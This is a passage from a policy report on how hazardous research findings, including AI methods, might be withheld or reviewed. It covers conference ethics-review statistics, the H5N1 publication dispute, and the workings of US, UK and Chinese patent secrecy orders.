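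- Are the altered models' harmful answers accurate, or have the models merely stopped refusing?
- Have you told the developers, and is there anything they can do about copies that people already have?
- Could a developer use the method to test a safeguard before releasing the next model?
- Which of your claims would readers be unable to check without the code?

The third question raises the main difficulty, which is that almost no fix can reach the copies already in circulation. By the break-even formula from the earlier worked example, publication is then acceptable on security grounds alone only if it barely changes the chance of misuse. That could well be true if free tools do the job equally well, which is why the first question matters so much.

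The fourth question could change the answer. If developers can use the method to find weak safeguards in unreleased models, publication protects those models' future users. Warning developers privately would provide some of the same protection, but would miss any developer the authors did not know about.

| Outcome | When it would make sense | How it would happen at NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance as submitted | Existing tools are as cheap and effective | The ethics reviewers find no serious added risk |
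| Acceptance with added safeguards | Developers can use the method to test new models | The authors add a tested defence and conditions of use to the final version |
| Acceptance without public code | The code would save unskilled attackers a lot of work | The authors answer "no" on code, give the reason and offer it to vetted researchers |
| Delay | Developers need time to strengthen a model they are about to release | The authors withdraw the paper and submit it later |
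| Rejection | The harm is grave and the authors refuse to address it | The program chairs reject the paper on ethical grounds |

Accepting the paper without public code seems best if the authors' answers are mixed. Other researchers could still study the weakness, and people who could not build the tool themselves would not get a finished one. But the paper would still have to explain the algorithm, so anyone who could code it from that explanation could rebuild the tool. If that would take a competent student one evening, withholding the code achieves very little, and the reviewers should decide as though the authors had released it.

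Delaying publication is the least effective option at a conference. NeurIPS has no published procedure for accepting a paper and holding it back until developers are ready. Authors can withdraw at any point, but waiting for the next annual conference could delay them by a year when the developers needed only two months. They could submit to another venue sooner, but its reviewers might never learn why they withdrew the paper.

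All of this assumes that the paper is still private. NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint under their own names before or during review, and reviewers are not allowed to search for it. If a team posted its full method in May, ethics reviewers who request cuts in July are asking it to remove material that has been public for two months. The reviewers can still do some good if the preprint came out without the code.

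A paper may become public even if NeurIPS rejects it. For two weeks after the decision deadline, its authors can choose to have the conference's reviewing site display it publicly, with their names and a label marking it as rejected. The handbook makes no exception for papers that the program chairs rejected as too harmful.

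## Whether ethics review catches dangerous findings

Conferences have published figures showing how often reviewers flag papers for ethics review and what happens to them afterwards. These figures are only a rough guide to dangerous findings, because reviewers also flag papers for plagiarism, underpaid workers or biased datasets.

### How many papers reviewers flag and reject

In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, about 3%. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference accepted eight of these on condition that their authors made changes, and that all eight got in. The conference rejected one because its authors could not have made the changes in time.

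All the rows below except the NeurIPS one come from ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a shared record that ethics chairs at language processing conferences fill in themselves.

| Conference | Flagged | Given an ethics review | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 | 250 | 8 | 1 |
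| ACL-IJCNLP 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these counts are uncertain. For NAACL 2021, a related conference, the shared record lists 15 conditional acceptances and four rejections, but the conference's programme chairs, Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021), report seven and one in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*. A count of zero rejections can also mislead. According to ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021), the ethics committee ruled only on papers already on track for acceptance, and several that it would have rejected had already failed technical review.

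Many flagged papers turn out to have no apparent ethical problem. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that this was true of 103 of the 419 papers flagged in the main track. In the datasets track, reviewers flagged 81 papers and confirmed problems in 31. The ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four of those 31.

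The next year, NeurIPS (2023) counted 502 flags among 13,321 submissions, and the rate fell from 4.4% to 3.8%. NeurIPS took the fall as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but it could equally mean that reviewers were noticing fewer problems. The category closest to hazardous findings, "inappropriate potential applications and impact", accounted for 76 papers in the main track, or 0.6% of submissions there.

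### How many they miss

These figures don't include dangerous papers that nobody flagged. The best evidence on those comes from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three were flagged by both. That is more than the 0.6 or so expected by chance, but it means a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. A blatantly dangerous paper might be less likely to be missed, since many of the flags were false alarms, but three papers are too few to tell.

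Ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other. The percentages that Bengio and colleagues give imply that, among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw no issue in about 35% of cases, they split in 26%, and neither cleared the paper in 39%.

Late in the 2021 process, the chairs searched submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers should have flagged, including work on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. A keyword search takes little effort and is worth doing, but it finds only kinds of danger that somebody has already thought of, so it can miss a new attack that doesn't have a name yet.

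The reviewers' expertise did not match the problems either. Technical reviewers flagged 51 papers for privacy and security, but only 34 of the 105 ethics reviewers that NeurIPS recruited that year knew about those subjects. Discrimination and fairness had 92 knowledgeable ethics reviewers for 34 flagged papers. The list of specialisms had no entry for biology or weapons, so a reviewer worried about a model that designs toxins would have had to choose something like "inappropriate applications", and the paper might not have reached anyone who knew chemistry.

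### What authors write about harm

Reviewers depend heavily on what authors tell them. NeurIPS required impact statements in 2020, and *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected all 1,898 and compared them by subject, country and type of employer. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) sorted a sample of 300 by theme and found that authors differed in how specific and certain they were about consequences, which ranged from privacy and jobs to the environment. It also noted that official guidance on writing the statements was limited. Neither study could determine from the statements whether anyone had changed their research.

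Computer security has an older tradition of disclosure, but many of its papers do not discuss ethics. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers from the field's four leading conferences in 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839. Most of those were about theory, proofs or system designs, and the conferences did not yet require a discussion. Still, only 159 papers weighed risks against benefits, while 257 mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Authors seem to find it easier to report that they followed a procedure than to argue that publication does more good than harm.

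Researchers who recognise a danger do not always act on it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and found that 57% acknowledged the dual-use problem but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure. Papers that acknowledged the problem were much more likely to offer general defensive advice. They also reported concrete countermeasures more often, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

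Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, many of whom had reviewed papers. One said, "I don't think you can determine if the research was done ethically," and thought a reviewer could only judge how well the authors had written about it.

### What happens after a rejection

By the time anyone reviews a paper, its authors have usually collected the data, built the system and run the experiments. They can still cut a paragraph or withhold some code, but they are unlikely to start again.

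*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ethics flags have any lasting effect. It used ICLR submissions because the conference makes rejected papers and their reviews public. Among 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, the researchers found 2,498 with a flag, and the yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later versions of these and confirmed 446 by reading each alongside the original submission.

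| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 |
| Mainly wording | 153 |
| Procedures, methods or both | 76 |

Authors changed the research itself in 17% of cases. Reading 25 review histories more closely, Nishi and colleagues found authors who made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions from the next version. One author they interviewed said that reviews are "mostly to filter out papers".

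The 17% figure is somewhat weaker evidence against ethics review than it appears. Some flags were probably false alarms, as at NeurIPS, so there was nothing to fix. The study also leaves out anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have. On the other hand, some authors in the 17% may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

Authors in ACL's review system get their reviews before choosing whether to submit to a particular conference, so they can take a flagged paper elsewhere. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), ethics reviewers recommended rejecting four papers in 2024. Only one was submitted to that year's main ACL conference, which rejected it. Of 26 others with serious issues, seven were submitted and three were accepted. The 22 papers that were not submitted to the conference could still go to other venues.

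A preprint posted before review is also hard to take back, because the largest preprint server for AI papers keeps earlier versions public after the authors withdraw a paper. Biology's main preprint server, bioRxiv, partly addresses this problem by checking submissions for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk before posting them. An AI server could do the same, but a volunteer doing a quick check would miss much of what ethics reviewers miss even with two weeks to read.

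### The "hypocrite commits" paper

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent a few patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The patches appeared to fix small bugs but would have introduced security flaws. The researchers wanted to learn whether open-source projects would catch such "hypocrite commits", as they called them, and did not ask the maintainers for consent. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper.

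Sri Ramulu and colleagues recount that the problem came up during peer review, when someone advised the researchers to contact their university's institutional review board, which protects people who take part in studies. The board decided that the work did not involve human subjects. The conference treated this decision as showing that the research was acceptable, although it settled only whether the rules for studies on people applied. When the experiment became widely known in April 2021, a senior kernel maintainer banned contributions from the whole university, and the researchers withdrew the paper.

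In response, the symposium set up a research ethics committee to examine flagged papers, conferences added ethics boxes to their review forms, and USENIX Security later required every paper to discuss ethics. These reforms address the reliance on an outside board that lacks the expertise, but they do little about timing, because the committee reads finished papers. It could have refused this one, but only after the maintainers had spent their time on fake patches.

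### The H5N1 papers, 2011 to 2012

In biology, a panel of experts once asked *Science* and *Nature* to cut the dangerous parts out of two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with US government funding, found a small number of mutations that let versions of the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The teams submitted their papers in August 2011.

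The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of scientists and security specialists, for advice. In December it announced a unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board thought a pandemic from such a virus could be so severe that even a small chance of misuse outweighed the benefits of full publication. The journals were willing to cooperate if the government found a way to give the details to scientists who needed them.

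Public-health laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had the strongest claim to the details, but export controls and freedom-of-information law made it hard to share them only with selected foreigners. The board also had less left to protect, because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September.

In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which lasted a year. In February, the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, most of them flu specialists, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board met again in late March to consider revised versions, and voted 18 to 0 for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

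By then, Fouchier's revised paper had made clear that the virus was less deadly to ferrets infected through the air than many had feared. The board had also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations would help people watch for dangerous strains in the wild, and it knew that if the paper were redacted, there was no system for getting the full version to those who needed it. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publication, complained that the organisers had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce a vote in favour.

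*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention soon compiled an inventory of H5N1 mutations for laboratories to look for. No known attack has used either paper, but this is only weak support for the second vote because such attacks are rare anyway.

### How US policy moved upstream

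On the day the board began its March meeting, the government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to review any project they were funding that involved one of seven types of experiment with any of 15 pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy required universities to screen their own projects too. That October, the government paused new funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them, but only a handful went through that review in the following years.

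In May 2024, the government combined these rules into a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, and to pause federal funding for what the order calls dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

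Since 2012, oversight has generally moved away from editing papers and towards deciding which experiments to fund. The H5N1 case helps explain this shift, because the board had only bad options once the results existed.

### What a panel for AI would need

Before an AI review panel could cut details from papers, it would need a system for storing them and controlling who can see them. The board that reviewed the H5N1 studies had no such system, whereas the 2025 DNA-screening team had managed access ready when its study was published.

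An AI panel would also need to be quick. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If reviewers flagged 0.6% of the 2025 submissions for harmful applications, the same share as in 2023, NeurIPS alone would send the panel about 130 papers a year. The board that reviewed the two H5N1 papers held its final vote about seven months after they were submitted. An AI panel would have to clear most papers within days and save its time for the few that could do severe harm.

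The makeup of a review panel matters a great deal. A mixed board of scientists and security experts voted for redaction, but two months later a meeting dominated by flu researchers favored publication. Both groups had relevant knowledge, and both probably had blind spots. A panel reviewing a paper on automated hacking would ideally include people who defend networks, people who train models, and someone whose career does not depend on the field's freedom to publish.

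Finally, authors would have to submit papers to the panel before posting preprints. They might do this if the panel protected their claim to priority, as Breit's committee did in 1940. The main AI venues would also have to agree in advance to follow the panel's advice. Otherwise, authors could take a refused paper to a venue that had not agreed.

### Should review be earlier and stronger?

People who want stronger ethics review mostly want it to happen earlier. Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences require a short ethics submission before the experiments are done, and that authors confidentially tell the next venue about any earlier ethics flags. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommended using expert panels, keeping a record of papers rejected because of their risks, and having researchers publish their expected results before they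 start.

Stanford University has tried reviewing projects at the funding stage. Its Ethics and Society Review held back certain AI grants until applicants had discussed their project's risks to society with a panel. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year and 58% of surveyed applicants said it had influenced their project's design. The 58% and the 17% are not comparable, because applicants' statements about their funder's new programme are weaker evidence than Nishi and colleagues' observations of papers. But it makes sense that people change a plan more readily than a finished study.

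Early review can also miss dangerous findings. The H5N1 teams set out to learn whether the virus could become transmissible, so a panel reading their proposals could have seen the danger. But the 2022 drug-discovery team originally planned to find medicines, and a panel would have approved those plans. A venue would therefore need later checks as well as early ones to catch unexpected dangers.

Critics worry that researchers would evade strict review. Researchers at a company need neither a grant nor a conference, so if review becomes a nuisance they can post a preprint or keep the work internal. This concern is largely right about companies but less persuasive about academics, who need publications and grants. A panel that gave private advice and helped to warn defenders would also offer academics something in return.

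Another objection is that ethics review could become censorship, because "possible harm" is vague enough for a reviewer to use against research that is merely unpopular or embarrassing to a sponsor. A short list of covered experiments, like the US one from 2012, reduces that risk, as do written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal. But a short list goes out of date, and AI changes faster than the list of dangerous pathogens.

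The best-supported objection is delay. The flu researchers' pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year, and the 2014 funding pause lasted three years. A panel could set a deadline after which authors may publish unless it has given a specific reason to wait. A dangerous paper would sometimes get through because the panel was slow, but without a deadline the panel has little reason to finish.

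Review can also draw attention to the hazard. The argument over redaction made the two flu papers famous, and anyone looking for a dangerous experiment learned which journals to watch. Panels can limit this by working in confidence, but then outsiders cannot check for the censorship that critics fear. If an entry in the Montreal institute's record of rejected papers names the technique, it also points attackers to it. Yearly totals by broad subject would reveal much less, and would at least show how many papers the panel rejected.

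## How a patent secrecy order is imposed, obeyed and ended

A patent secrecy order binds the inventor everywhere, unlike a conference's request for cuts. The US government can issue one only on an invention described in a patent application, so an inventor who never applies stays outside the secrecy order system.

The United States first used secrecy orders in the First World War and revived them in the Second. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended them into peacetime. Nestor's *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* explains that the peace treaty the country was about to sign with Japan would have ended the wartime powers and opened the inventions then held secret. The Act now forms sections 181 to 188 of the patent title of the U.S. Code. It covers inventions made in the United States, whatever the inventor's citizenship, according to Locke in *The Invention Secrecy Act*.

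### Screening and referral

The patent office screens every application, including provisional ones, the short filings that many start-ups use to secure an early filing date. BlueIron IP's *What is the purpose of reviewing patent applications for national security*, a patent firm's summary of the official manual, says the screeners decide whether the inventor may file abroad, whether the Department of Energy or NASA might have rights in the invention, and whether publication could harm national security. In a court declaration quoted in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), Robert Stoll, a former commissioner of patents, said a few dozen of the office's about 10,000 employees do this work.

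The screeners work from the Patent Security Category Review List. The 1971 edition is public because the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, obtained it under freedom-of-information law. Its entries range from chemical warfare agents to inflatable boats and noise devices for psychological warfare. One very broad entry covers any weapons system with a component that would produce a "unique result". Another covers solar generators that are more than 20% efficient, a level many rooftop panels now exceed.

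The government has also released a 2009 edition, with almost everything blacked out. The current list is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it mentions machine learning or methods of finding software flaws. Inventors get little other warning. The standard application form has a box for inventions that may fall under a secrecy order, but as Nestor points out, neither the form nor the regulation it cites explains what might count as a threat.

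If a screener is worried about an application, the office refers it to the agencies that might object. Within the Defense Department, it goes to the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), according to DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews*. The Department of Energy and any other agency the president has designated can also review applications. Everyone who reads a privately owned application during this process must sign and date an acknowledgement, which stays in the file.

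### Two tests for secrecy

If the government has a property interest in the invention, often because it paid for the research, the U.S. Code requires only that the agency head believe publication "might" be detrimental to national security.

Before a secrecy order can be imposed on a private invention, the commissioner of patents must think that publication might be detrimental and show the application to the defence agencies. One of those agencies must then conclude that publication "would" be detrimental. The resulting order is called a John Doe order.

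The second test is worded more strictly, but it may not be much stricter in practice. In both cases the agency's opinion is enough, and the commissioner cannot refuse once the agency has given it. Neither procedure lets the inventor argue against the order before it arrives.

The Act does not define national security. In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on whether the government should also hold back applications whose publication would damage the country's economic security. Congress has not added that ground. If it did, the government could hold back many harmless AI methods simply because they are valuable.

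### What each type of order permits

The commissioner can issue three types of order. USPTO's *Secrecy and License To Export* (2025), a Federal Register notice, describes their purposes, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives how many of each the office issued in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024.

| Type | When the office uses it | What the inventor may still do | New orders, fiscal 2024 |
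|---|---|---|---|
| I: permit for foreign filing in certain countries | The invention contains technical data under export control | Use and share it for legitimate business inside the United States, and file in allied countries that have security agreements with it | 145 |
| II: permit for disclosing classified information | The application contains classified or classifiable data | Share it with people who may handle classified material | 103 |
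| III: general order | Neither of the others fits | Tell nobody new without the commissioner's written consent | 102, plus 6 from outside the Defense Department |

The types differ greatly in how much they disrupt a business. A company under a Type I order can still hire engineers and sell to American customers. If the agency wants to do more than control exports, a start-up with no security clearances is more likely to receive a Type III order, which could stop it from explaining its product to an investor.

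Because an order covers the invention itself, the inventor must also tell the office about any other application that contains a significant part of it, according to BlueIron IP's *Patent Law FAQ*. Dropping the application therefore might not free the inventor to publish.

A secrecy order's standard wording forbids disclosure to anyone who did not know of the invention before the order's date, including the owner's employees. Colleagues who already know can keep working on it together. The inventor must warn any American who knows about the invention that the order exists and what the penalties are. Under the USPTO's manual, however, the inventor must not tell foreign nationals about the order, and must instead report to the office who they are and what they learned.

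This rule makes sense for a weapon that an inventor has mentioned to a foreign buyer, but it's awkward for an AI laboratory, where many staff may be foreign nationals. A colleague who has never heard of the order could also publish the method without committing a crime under it.

Besides the fine and prison term, an inventor who breaks an order can lose any chance of a patent. The commissioner can declare the invention abandoned as of the date of the violation, which also forfeits all claims against the government. Filing abroad in breach of the order can have the same result.

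### Examination behind closed doors

When an application is under a secrecy order, staff delete it from the office's electronic file system, convert it to paper and give it to the Licensing and Review section, according to USPTO's *Handling of Applications under Secrecy Order and/or Bearing National Security Markings*. The office keeps these records in a locked vault.

USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases* says that examiners with security clearances still read the application in a secure location and judge it by the usual standards. If they find that the invention deserves a patent, examination stops and the office withholds the patent until the order ends. If they reject the application, the applicant must appeal or otherwise respond to keep it pending, though the office normally won't schedule a hearing on an appeal while the order lasts. An agency can also stop examination by showing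 that examination itself might jeopardise the national interest, in which case the office seals the file.

### Renewal, petition and release

A peacetime order lasts a year at most. The agency can renew it for another year, any number of times, by affirming that the national interest still requires secrecy. Wars and national emergencies suspend this limit. An order in force during a declared emergency continues until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman's 1950 declaration kept orders in force until the late 1970s.

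An inventor who wants to end an order can first talk informally to the agency that requested it. If the sensitive material is not needed to explain the invention, removing it from the application may be enough. That is unlikely to help with a hazardous AI method, because the dangerous part is usually the method itself.

An inventor can formally seek to end the order by filing a petition for rescission. The inventor might argue, for example, that the order is futile because somebody else has already published the same thing, and would attach copies of the publication. The petition must also identify any government contract behind the work, or state that there was none. The patent office forwards the petition to the defence agency that requested the order, and that agency decides. If it refuses, the inventor has 60 days to appeal to the secretary of commerce. Challenging the order in court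 is difficult.

An inventor who petitions for a permit to disclose asks only to share the invention with particular people, such as a manufacturer or a new employee, or to apply for patents in particular countries. The inventor has to name all of these people and countries.

Few owners petition against secrecy orders. The 2025 notice estimates that the office will receive five petitions for rescission a year and 20 for disclosure or modification, while more than 6,000 orders are in force. Cost is probably not what deters owners, since a rescission petition takes an estimated three hours of legal work, or about $1,300. Many owners are military contractors who may see no point in objecting. Others may not know what to argue, since an agency need not explain its concerns to them. The office received no comments when it invited the public to comment on these procedures, according to USPTO's *Secrecy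 and License to Export* (2026).

The commissioner may rescind a secrecy order only after the agencies say that disclosure is no longer harmful. The office then allows the patent if the examiners have approved it. This can take decades. In one example from the Federation of American Scientists, an inventor applied in April 1989 for a patent on a laser system for tracking and pointing, and the office granted it in June 2015. Current law adds a day to a patent's term for each day of secrecy, but the market for the invention may be gone by then.

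The office now rescinds orders less often. From fiscal 2005 to 2007, it rescinded 225 orders, or about 1.5% of those in force each year. From 2020 to 2024, it rescinded 81, or less than 0.3% a year.

### Filing abroad

Without section 184 of the Code, inventors could easily evade the system by applying in another country first. The section bars anyone from filing a foreign application on an invention made in the United States until six months after the US filing, unless the patent office grants a foreign filing licence. The US application counts as a request for this licence, which for most inventions arrives with the filing receipt.

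Once the six months are over, an inventor with no secrecy order can file abroad without a licence. That gives the agencies a strong reason to finish their review within six months, although the Act sets no deadline.

An inventor who wants to file abroad first can ask for a licence without first filing a US application. The office expects 6,948 such petitions a year, at a standard fee of $235. It also expects 144 petitions a year for retroactive licences from people who filed abroad without one by mistake, which it can grant only if the invention did not require secrecy. An inventor who files abroad without a licence loses the right to a US patent, and doing so wilfully carries a maximum of two years in prison, the same as breaking a secrecy order.

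These rules depend on where the invention was made, which may be hard to determine when engineers in California and London have built a training method together. Such a team may need clearance from both governments before filing anywhere.

### How many orders there are

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 orders were in force.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Rescinded | John Doe orders | In force at year's end |
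|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 0 | 6,471 |
| 2025 (unconfirmed) | 102 | 30 | 18 | 6,543 |

The figures up to 2024 come from the patent office, through the Federation of American Scientists. Those for 2025 come from weaker sources. The total and the number of John Doe orders come from *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney. The counts of new and rescinded orders come from an anonymous web article, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), which is dated before the year it describes. The numbers add up, since 6,471 plus 102 minus 30 is 6,543. They are probably right, but the patent office's table would be better evidence.

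New orders nearly tripled in 2024. The Navy asked for 168 and the Air Force for 113, and none were imposed on a private inventor. The reason for the increase is not clear from the published figures. The number of orders imposed on private inventors, known as John Doe orders, varies widely from year to year. In fiscal 2018, they made up 43 of the 85 new orders, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

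Counting all new orders, about 0.02% of patent applications received a secrecy order in 2025 and 0.06% in 2024. People who want to reassure inventors often cite 0.003%, which matches the 18 John Doe orders of 2025 divided by roughly 600,000 applications a year. That figure leaves out every invention in which the government has an interest. IPWatchdog's figure of about 50 orders a year fits 2020 and 2021 but is far below the later numbers.

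Even the corrected percentages understate the risk for a sensitive invention, because most of the 600,000 applications are for inventions of no military interest. In a 1997 law review article, Sabing Lee wrote that 5% to 10% of the applications the military reviewed received orders. That share may have changed since, but for the owner of a new method for breaking into computers, the reviewed applications are a better comparison than all patent applications.

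No secrecy order on an AI invention appears to be on public record. The documents collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* mention none. This is weak evidence that no such order exists, because the statistics are broken down by agency and type, not by technology, and people who know about an order risk prosecution if they describe the invention. The armed forces pay for a lot of AI research, so some recent orders may well cover it. If those orders last as long as the one on the 1989 laser system, the public will learn about them around 2050.

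### A start-up receives an order

Suppose a start-up in Pittsburgh invents a way to train an AI model to find flaws in software without seeing the source code. It has eight employees, no government funding and no security clearances. The two founders are the only named inventors. One of their engineers, who knows the method, is an Indian citizen. The example below applies real rules to invented dates and decisions.

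| Date | What happens | What it means for the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2027 | The founders file a US patent application | The screening begins |
| February 2027 | The filing receipt arrives without a foreign filing licence | This is the first sign that a screener has concerns |
| March to May 2027 | Defence agencies read the application | The founders may still publish |
| 20 May 2027 | The commissioner issues a Type III order | The founders withdraw a paper from a conference and stop briefing investors |
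| 1 September 2027 | They petition for rescission and for a permit to brief one investor | The agency behind the order will decide both |
| 1 December 2027 | The agency grants the permit but refuses rescission | They have until 30 January 2028 to appeal |
| 12 January 2028 | The usual one-year deadline for filing abroad passes | Without a permit to file there, they probably lose their foreign patents |
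| 20 May 2028 | The agency renews the order, as it does again in 2029 and 2030 | The ban continues |
| 12 July 2028 | Eighteen months have passed since filing | The office would normally publish the application, but does not |
| March 2029 | A cleared examiner approves the invention | The office still grants no patent |
| 20 November 2030 | The agency withdraws its objection and the commissioner rescinds the order | The founders may publish and the office can finish the patent |

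The founders could legally have published between January and May 2027. If they had posted a preprint in April, the order would have come too late to keep the method from anyone who had downloaded the preprint, and the founders would have had a good argument that the order was futile.

In May they have to sort their staff by citizenship. They warn the American employees and report the Indian engineer to the patent office, without telling her why the paper is gone. They also cannot teach the method to a new hire, which is a serious problem for a company of eight people.

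The order restricts disclosure, so the start-up may be able to keep running the method on its own servers and selling the results. But a customer might learn something about the method from the results, and some commentators interpret secrecy orders as barring sales too, so a careful lawyer would ask for a permit.

Meanwhile, a rival that has never heard of the order may invent and publish the same method. The start-up would have no patent to enforce, but it could attach the rival's paper to a new petition as evidence that the method is already public.

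The patent would arrive in 2031 and run until about the middle of 2050 instead of January 2047. By then the start-up may not exist. Even this example is optimistic, because at recent rates of rescission, orders rarely end after only three and a half years. If the agency had asked for a Type I order instead, the founders could have hired Americans, briefed American investors and filed in allied countries on time.

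### The United Kingdom and China

Section 22 of the UK's Patents Act 1977 works much like the American system. The comptroller, who heads the UK patent office, checks applications against a government minister's descriptions of sensitive information. If publication might prejudice national security, the comptroller may forbid or restrict it. The application can proceed until it is ready for grant, but the office does not publish it or grant the patent while the ban lasts. Anyone who breaks the ban can be imprisoned for up to two years, as in the United States.

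The biggest difference for AI is that British law also covers "the safety of the public". That could include a method that would help ordinary criminals attack hospitals, even if no foreign power were interested in it. An American agency would have to describe the danger as one to national security. The comptroller can impose a ban on the ground of public safety alone, but it lapses within three months of the normal publication date unless the minister agrees that publication would be harmful.

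The minister must then reconsider the question within nine months of filing and at least once every 12 months after that. An American agency must also make a new finding each year, so on paper neither government can keep an invention secret indefinitely without review.

Britain restricts foreign filing less than the United States does. Section 23 applies only to UK residents whose applications contain military technology or information that might endanger national security or public safety. They can file abroad six weeks after filing at home if the comptroller has not issued a ban, or earlier with permission. American inventors must wait six months or get a licence, whatever the invention.

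The secrecy rules in China's Patent Law cover inventions that involve national security or the "major interests" of the state, a broader phrase than the American one. Anyone who completes an invention in China must request a confidentiality examination before filing abroad, or lose the right to a Chinese patent. Leaking a state secret in a foreign application can also lead to prosecution. Unlike the United States and Britain, China can grant a patent while keeping it secret, so the inventor of a dangerous AI method would own a patent that the public could not read. A separate office handles defence patents.

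## Whether secrecy orders would contain hazardous AI knowledge

A secrecy order on a dangerous AI method would help only if the people who might misuse the method could not learn it another way. Supporters of such orders can cite the Second World War, when the United States issued thousands of them, apparently with success, while sceptics can cite cryptography, where orders on algorithms were withdrawn within months.

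### The case for orders

"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (2022) could warn of the danger and leave out the method, but a patent applicant has to include it. Under a secrecy order, the inventor can describe the whole method and keep the filing date without outsiders learning it.

Officials may also know of a danger that the inventor cannot see. In the 1970s, IBM researchers working on what became the US Data Encryption Standard discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers. IBM kept it secret after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. An outsider who had found the same attack in 1980 could not have known which ciphers it threatened. Similarly, an intelligence agency might know that a hostile group lacks only one step of an automated cyberattack, and that a start-up's patent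 application describes that step.

A secrecy order also binds people who would refuse a request to withhold their findings. The physicists' 1939 plan failed because Joliot-Curie's team chose to publish. An American inventor who published despite a secrecy order could go to prison.

Finally, the government already has screeners, cleared examiners and a locked vault, and it has used them on computing before. In 1991, private inventors received 506 of the 774 new secrecy orders, some of them for software and semiconductors. Both the 1971 and 2009 editions of the screeners' list have a "Computers" heading. To cover hazardous AI methods, the agencies might need only new entries on that list and more staff who understand machine learning.

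Most legal scholars who write about the Invention Secrecy Act criticise it, but in 2001 James W. Parrett Jr. of William & Mary Law School argued that limited secrecy could be justified for biotechnology patents, because the risks of disclosure in that emerging field were still poorly understood. Nobody appears to have published an equally developed case for AI, but similar reasoning applies. Officials cannot take back a method once it is public, so a short order gives them time to find out how dangerous it is before deciding whether to release it. Keeping the secrecy limited would be difficult, because the risks of most new AI methods are poorly understood and the same argument could justify an order on almost any of them.

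### What 11,000 wartime orders did

During the Second World War, the United States issued secrecy orders at about 200 times the recent rate. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) puts the wartime total at about 11,200, or roughly one for every 25 patent applications filed. From 2005 to 2015, the patent office issued 1,171 orders and received 5.8 million applications.

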